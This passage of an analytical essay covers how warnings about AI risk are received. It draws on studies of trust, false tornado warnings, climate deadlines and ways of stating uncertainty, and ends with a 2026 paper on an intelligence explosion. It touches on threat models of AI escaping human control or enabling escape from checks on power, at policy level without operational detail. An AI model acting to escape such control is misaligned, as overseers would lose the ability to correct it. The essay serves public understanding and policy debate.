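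Kestin and Soares also found that people, especially newcomers, became more confident in their estimates, which they interpret as a sign that the audience had gained clarity. Good public speaking could equally explain the change, since a skilled sceptic might have made the same newcomers just as confident in a lower estimate. The survey is decent evidence that warnings can change the beliefs of people who come to listen, but it cannot show whether their new beliefs were more accurate.

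Critics of hype often object to words that make software sound human, such as "think" and "hallucinate", because they expect such words to inflate what readers believe AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style models or recommendation systems. Half of the main packets used human-like language. One included the claim that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the matching packet referred to the mechanisms behind them.

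The choice of words made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured a similar effect for both kinds of language on 12 of the 13 measures and was unclear on the last. The measures covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

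Of the 815 people, 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers instead, as a check that reading could change anyone's views in one sitting. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is closer to the main concern of the warnings. The loss of faith in testing is a concern for campaigners because many of the rules they propose depend on tests.

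Hou and colleagues had funding from the US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government programme, and had no evident stake in the result. Their participants came from a paid survey site and were not typical of the country. The study covered only one sitting, so human-like language might still affect people who encounter it daily. For now, the content of a claim appears to matter more than its vocabulary, and a speaker who avoids the word "think" can still overstate a danger.

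### Distrust and the demand for rules

When people stop believing AI companies, they may want more regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023, part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. They looked for answers that correlated with support for slowing AI development and for banning certain kinds of advanced AI.

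The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. Among otherwise similar people, someone whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher supported a slowdown 0.27 standard deviations less. Someone whose trust in government was one standard deviation higher supported it 0.23 standard deviations more. The effects on support for bans were in the same directions but smaller, particularly for trust in companies.

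Trust in government was related to support for a slowdown only when comparing people with similar trust in companies and in AI itself. Without that comparison, there was almost no relation, because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies, and the two kinds of trust are related to support in opposite ways. Trust in government was measured largely with questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the result fits the experiment with hopeful messages, in which people supported regulation more when they thought it would work.

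Perceived risk mattered more than any kind of trust. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with 0.49 more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. Once Bullock and colleagues took perceived risk into account, the link between trust in companies and support for a slowdown halved, and the link with support for bans disappeared. People who trust the companies probably want fewer rules because they see less danger.

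This doesn't prove that distrust makes people want rules, because people who already want to slow AI down may come to dislike the companies speeding it up. The survey is more than three years old, but its results are consistent with the polls of September 2026, in which most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and a large majority wanted independent safety standards. An executive whose warnings sound self-serving may lose credibility without weakening public support for regulating his company.

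Distrust of government can still limit support for regulation. Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted bureaucracy and accepted regulation grudgingly, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

### From belief to action

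People can support strict AI rules without expecting extinction. In the AIMS survey, respondents on average slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction (3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7) but leaned towards banning AI smarter than humans (4.66 on the same scale). Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch", all of which resemble proposals that were before Congress that autumn. A campaign for such rules may not need to convince people that extinction is likely.

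Turning support into action is much harder. When Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Data centres give people an easier way to act, because residents can turn up when a town council votes on a particular building, whereas there are no local votes on superintelligence.

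Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and testing before release. They compare this with how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that this approach could stall at minor rules, such as age limits on chatbots.

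The strategy also risks damaging credibility. A campaigner who is driven by fear of extinction but talks only about jobs, because jobs do better in tests, is concealing the reason for the campaign. Opponents of California's SB 1047 emphasized its supporters' fears even though the bill's author discussed them openly, and they could have used those fears more effectively if he had hidden them. The Engagious script avoided this problem by starting with present harms and then stating the catastrophic ones plainly.

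Nearly all of this evidence is about the general public, but legislators and their staff decide what becomes law. They may respond differently because they have advisers and more time for the details, and do not need to feel angry before they act. The campaign group ControlAI has used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. This suggests that such warnings, which the public ranked last, can work in private meetings, but nobody has compared them with other messages given to similar politicians.

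It is also unclear how long these changes last. Hou and colleagues questioned people right after they finished reading, and Kestin and Soares did so at the end of the talk. A belief that rises by 12 points in an evening may have returned to its original level a month later, or it may grow as the person reads more.

The biggest gap in this research concerns the charge of crying wolf. None of these researchers gave people a warning, let its date pass without a disaster and then gave them another. They could do so with a simple experiment, telling one group in January that experts expect a serious AI incident by June, telling a second group the same thing without a date, and giving both a fresh warning in July. If no incident had occurred, the difference between the groups would show how much a missed date reduces the next speaker's credibility. Until someone does this for AI, the closest evidence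 comes from false alarms about other hazards.

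## When to sound an alarm and how strongly

If people wait for proof before warning of a disaster, the warning may come too late to help, but if they warn early and nothing happens, fewer people may listen next time. American weather forecasters face this choice whenever a storm might produce a tornado. About 74% of their tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). Forecasters could avoid most false alarms by waiting until somebody saw a tornado touch down, but that would take away minutes people need to reach shelter.

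The argument for warning early about AI is that there may be very little time to respond later. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare before it began.

### Why a false alarm can be worth its cost

The boy who cried wolf was lying, but people now use the phrase for anyone who sincerely warns of something that then doesn't happen. One defence of AI warnings starts from this difference. If losing the flock were a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, the villagers would break even by answering every call when 99 in 100 were false alarms.

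On this view, most of a good lookout's alarms are false, and one quiet year is hardly evidence against her. But someone who only ever claims a small chance of disaster can excuse any number of false alarms. The usual remedy is to collect many of her forecasts and score them.

One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred dangers and ten of them occur, her average score is 0.09. An alarmist who says 50% every time scores 0.25, while someone who always says there is no danger scores 0.10, almost as good as the careful forecaster. It therefore takes many more forecasts to detect complacency than exaggeration. Because human extinction can happen at most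 once, AI forecasters can only build a record on smaller questions.

The wolf calculation also leaves out credibility. It assumes that the villagers answer the hundredth call as readily as the first, but in the fable they stay home when the wolf finally comes.

### A model with two warnings

A small model with invented numbers can include that downside. A disaster would cause a loss of 100. Heeding a warning causes a loss of 1 but halves the loss from a disaster. The chance of disaster is 5% now and 30% in a later period, and decision-makers heed a warning 60% of the time. An expert will certainly warn them in the later period and must decide whether to warn them now as well.

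If decision-makers heed her now, they avert an expected loss of 2.5 (5% of 50) at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1.5. They heed her only 60% of the time, so the expected gain from warning now is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If they heed a warning in the later period, the net gain is 14 (30% of 50, minus 1).

The first warning has a 95% chance of being a false alarm. If a false alarm cuts the chance that people will heed a later warning by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 40%, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.2 × 14 = 2.66. That is almost three times the gain, so she should wait. If it cuts the chance by only 5 points, the loss is about 0.67 and she should warn now. Warning now and waiting are equally good when the drop is just under 7 points.

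The result also depends on how likely the disaster is and how much the response costs. Someone who puts the present danger at 0.5% would not want decision-makers to heed the warning, because the response would cost 1 and avert an expected loss of only 0.25. Even at 5%, a response that costs 3 is not worth it. A small risk is therefore a better reason for compulsory reporting than for a moratorium.

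The model assumes that a later warning would still be useful. If there is a two-thirds chance that the later warning will come too late, the expected loss from the larger drop falls from 2.66 to about 0.89, and warning now is at least as good as waiting. The model also leaves out two effects. People may stop trusting experts who failed to warn them of a disaster, and decision-makers who respond to the first warning may learn something or build an institution that helps them later, even if that warning was false.

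The model also has only one speaker. In practice, the public may blame a whole field for one person's mistake, so a speaker who considers only her own reputation may warn too readily. But she may also warn too rarely, since she would suffer the ridicule alone while everyone would benefit from a useful warning.

Finally, a warning can be more or less forceful. Suppose a cautious version is heeded only 40% of the time, but a false alarm lowers later heeding by only 2 points. It gains 0.6 and loses about 0.27, for a net benefit of 0.33. The forceful version, which lowers later heeding by 5 points, has a net benefit of 0.23. With these numbers, the cautious warning is better, although fewer people act on it.

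### Evidence from tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good place to measure the drop because the preparedness paradox does not arise. Taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so nobody can claim that responding to a warning prevented one.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a higher share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical amount of variation between places, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people had ignored warnings.

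They also found that false alarms led to about as many casualties as longer notice prevented, so forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by issuing more or fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning and accepted that they will miss more tornadoes.

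Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, generally within a month, and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. For someone with a 60% chance of acting, the result implies that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher would lower that chance to about 55%, and a rate forty points higher would lower it to about 40%.

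These figures compare counties, but the model requires the effect of a single false alarm, which depends on how many warnings people have already had. If forecasters have issued 20 warnings and 15 were false, another false alarm raises the rate from 75% to 76%, which would lower the chance that people act by about half a percentage point. If they have issued only two and one was false, another raises the rate from 50% to 67% and would lower the chance by about eight percentage points, more than the break-even drop in the model. This calculation goes beyond what the data directly show, but it suggests that one false alarm hurts speakers with a short record much more than those with a long one.

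There are reasons to doubt the finding itself. Only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part. Most respondents thought false alarms were rare in their area, whatever the real rate. Their impression of the rate did not predict what they did, though it should if people ignore warnings because they have stopped believing them. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in some way that the study did not measure.

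A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter.

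Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. They had followed the threat and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the 16 people killed were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews could not include anyone who ignored the warnings and died, but they suggest that people may fail to act because nothing they can do would help. In the experiments on AI messages, hope similarly raised support for regulation.

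Laboratory experiments can establish cause more firmly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide night after night whether to pay to salt a town's roads against ice. Each participant saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the 354 participants showed a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect.

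Another experiment compared flat recommendations to act with probabilities. The recommendations suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because they sounded certain and then proved wrong. Probabilities were better at getting people to take precautions, and a forecast that gave both kept most of the advantages of each.

Overall, the effect of false alarms on the response to weather warnings seems to lie between no reduction and a substantial one. That range includes the model's break-even point, so an AI researcher cannot use it to decide whether to speak. AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the drop larger or smaller. A false tornado alarm casts doubt only on the forecast, because everyone knows that tornadoes exist. But no AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale that people fear, so a failed warning might make them doubt the danger itself. On the other hand,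 few members of the public will check an AI forecast years later, whereas they learn within an hour or so whether a tornado has come. Sheltering takes a family a few minutes, and slowing an industry is a far greater sacrifice, so legislators may demand a better record than families do.

### Deadlines in climate policy

Climate campaigners have more experience than AI researchers with warnings that include a date. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, concluded that global warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. In headlines, this became "12 years" to avoid catastrophe.

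*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a climate goal became a deadline. Governments had agreed to prevent dangerous climate change and expressed that goal as a temperature. Scientists converted the temperature into the amount of carbon dioxide the world could still emit, and then into the time left before emissions reached that amount. Journalists and campaigners took the earliest date in the range and treated it as a cliff edge, although the damage from warming is more likely to be gradual and intermittent. The later dates in the *AI 2027* forecasts were dropped in much the same way.

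Asayama and colleagues feared that people would become cynical when 2030 passed without the collapse they had been told to expect. They also thought a deadline would tempt politicians to extend it, for instance by letting temperatures exceed the limit for a while, and would alienate people who were not already worried. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan publicly.

They argued for these dangers but did not measure them, and the 2030 deadline has not yet passed. They also acknowledged that the deadline had helped create a sense of urgency, as school strikes spread around the world and the British parliament declared a climate emergency. A speaker who rejects dates because of the harm they may do later gives up some of that attention.

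Another deadline expired in 2020. Three years earlier, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked "Now what?" Anyone who took the essay's title literally could conclude either that it was too late or that the deadline had never been real, and neither conclusion is a reason to cut emissions.

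### Ranges, hedges and trust

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

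Trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range, and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two scores could have been chance. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who had written the report in the first experiment, but not in the second. The range did not reduce it in either.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a later experiment with 10,519 people on COVID-19 statistics. It found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source. People's reactions vary, however. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants but dishonest and incompetent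 to 8–20%.

These experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants to be open about uncertainty, but they mostly concern present facts that somebody could in principle count. People may react differently to uncertainty about the future. The ranges were also narrow. The unemployment range extends about 5% either side of the estimate, while informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI can differ a hundredfold. A speaker who says "between 0.1% and 10%" might seem to know nothing. The safer conclusion is that speakers should give numbers when they have them, because saying "there is some uncertainty" appears to reduce trust more and gives listeners less information.

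Some campaigners doubt that careful language can produce urgent action. They argue that overconfidence mainly bothers technical experts, whereas voters and politicians need a clear message. But politicians sometimes care about the evidence too. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a better study of where AI's abilities were heading.

### The case against understatement

In the two-period model, a warning is something to use when it will have the most effect. But listeners also learn from a warning what the speaker believes, which gives her a reason to be frank even when that is poor strategy. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but at a hearing she mentions only "some long-term concerns" because she wants the committee to take her seriously. What she says is true, but it gives the legislators a false idea of what she thinks. She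 is manipulating her audience, just as some people did when they exaggerated the Y2K bug to get attention.

Understatement can also mislead other experts. If each expert softens her statements to match those of calm colleagues, all of them may be worried while their public statements suggest that none is. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement said that people found it hard to voice such concerns. Anyone who later learns that an expert understated her concern also has reason to doubt her honesty.

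Doctors are similarly tempted to hide what they don't know. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* accepts that people dislike uncertainty, but argues that this need not stop doctors from disclosing it, since more may be at stake than brief unpleasantness. A patient told that a drug has anywhere from a 10% to a 70% chance of helping with chronic pain might still be quite certain that she wants it. Similarly, a legislator might support compulsory incident reporting whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 10%.

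People can be honest without mentioning extinction every time they speak. A researcher who testifies about deepfakes can keep to that subject, as long as she answers truthfully if a senator asks about her larger fears. If she gives an estimate, she has to say how uncertain it is, because a sincere estimate can still be wrong.

She may also believe her warning would do harm, for example by convincing a rival government that it must build the same technology first. That could justify silence, but it is a poor reason to tell people she is not worried.

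### One warning in four forms

The same fear, that AI will take over its own development and escape control, can become four quite different statements:

| Form | Example | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare probability | "There is a 10% chance that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe." | Almost nothing, from a single forecast |
| Date | "AI will be out of human control by 2029." | The end of 2029 |
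| Conditional claim | "If AI takes over AI research, progress could become too fast for people to control." | Automated research without faster progress |
| Observable trigger | "Once AI does half of a company's research with only high-level supervision, inspectors should approve each new model." | Evidence that passing the halfway mark brings no extra danger |

A bare probability helps people compare risks and shows how worried the speaker is, but it gives them no reasoning to examine. A predicted date attracts attention and is easy to check, so it can help an accurate forecaster build a reputation. It is also the form of warning most likely to produce an obvious false alarm.

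When a claim is conditional, listeners can see which step to dispute, and a delay doesn't prove the claim wrong. But that second advantage can also protect a bad argument, because the speaker can always say that the condition hasn't been met yet. To avoid this, the speaker has to say how anyone could tell that the condition has been met and what should happen then.

A trigger is useful when people disagree about the odds. A sceptic who thinks AI will never do half of a company's research gives up nothing, in her own view, by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. Anthropic reported a share of 26% for August 2026, so the example is not far-fetched. But companies produce these figures themselves and could change how they count.

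Drafting a good trigger for an alarm is hard. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line: no AI system should be able to improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) objects that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. If an engineer approves code after a quick glance, readers could disagree about whether a human remains in charge or the company has crossed the line.

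### A conditional warning from 2026

Chan and colleagues published their paper on an intelligence explosion on 28 September 2026, the same month as Coxon's resignation and the White House accord. Their warning has two conditional steps, and a reader can accept the first but reject the second. If AI automates most AI research, progress might accelerate enormously. If that happens, people might lose control of AI, or a government or company might use it to escape the usual checks on power.

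The paper gives reasons for doubt at each step. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. The supplement also presents its numbers as rough. It estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so those computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than present systems.

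Some important caveats are easy to miss. The main text's central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, are all above 1, which would mean accelerating progress. An endnote gives uncertainty ranges for the three subfields of AI behind those estimates, and two of them extend well below 1, one down to 0.38. For those two subfields, the data do not rule out slowing progress. The paper also expresses its overall doubt in phrases such as "much uncertainty" rather than giving a probability of an explosion. The experiments on trust suggest that hedging in words is less persuasive than hedging with numbers, although no number may have been defensible.

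The warning includes a testable prediction. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. The paper's average figures imply that after full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, so the next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. If AI did all the research and the doublings still took 4.5 months, those figures would be wrong.

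A conditional warning is easier to defend than a predicted date, but a reporter can still remove its uncertainty by changing one word. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, a report for Axios, kept most of the paper's caveats, telling readers that an intelligence explosion was far from certain and listing the obstacles. But the report also said that AI able to improve itself "will create" an intelligence explosion, where the paper had said that it could.

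Chan and colleagues would begin with compulsory reporting, which imposes little burden. They also want governments to prepare stronger tools, such as limits on how quickly AI capabilities may grow, and to use them as evidence emerges. They admit that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

The hardest decision would be when to use those tools. The paper concedes that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, so officials might still be arguing about whether one had begun while it was under way. If they waited for three doublings, each faster than the last, they would be acting about ten and a half months after full automation, on the paper's average figures. AI progress would already be more than twice as fast as before, and about half a year later it would be ten times as fast. Officials who wanted more time would have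 to act on an earlier, less reliable sign and accept more false alarms.
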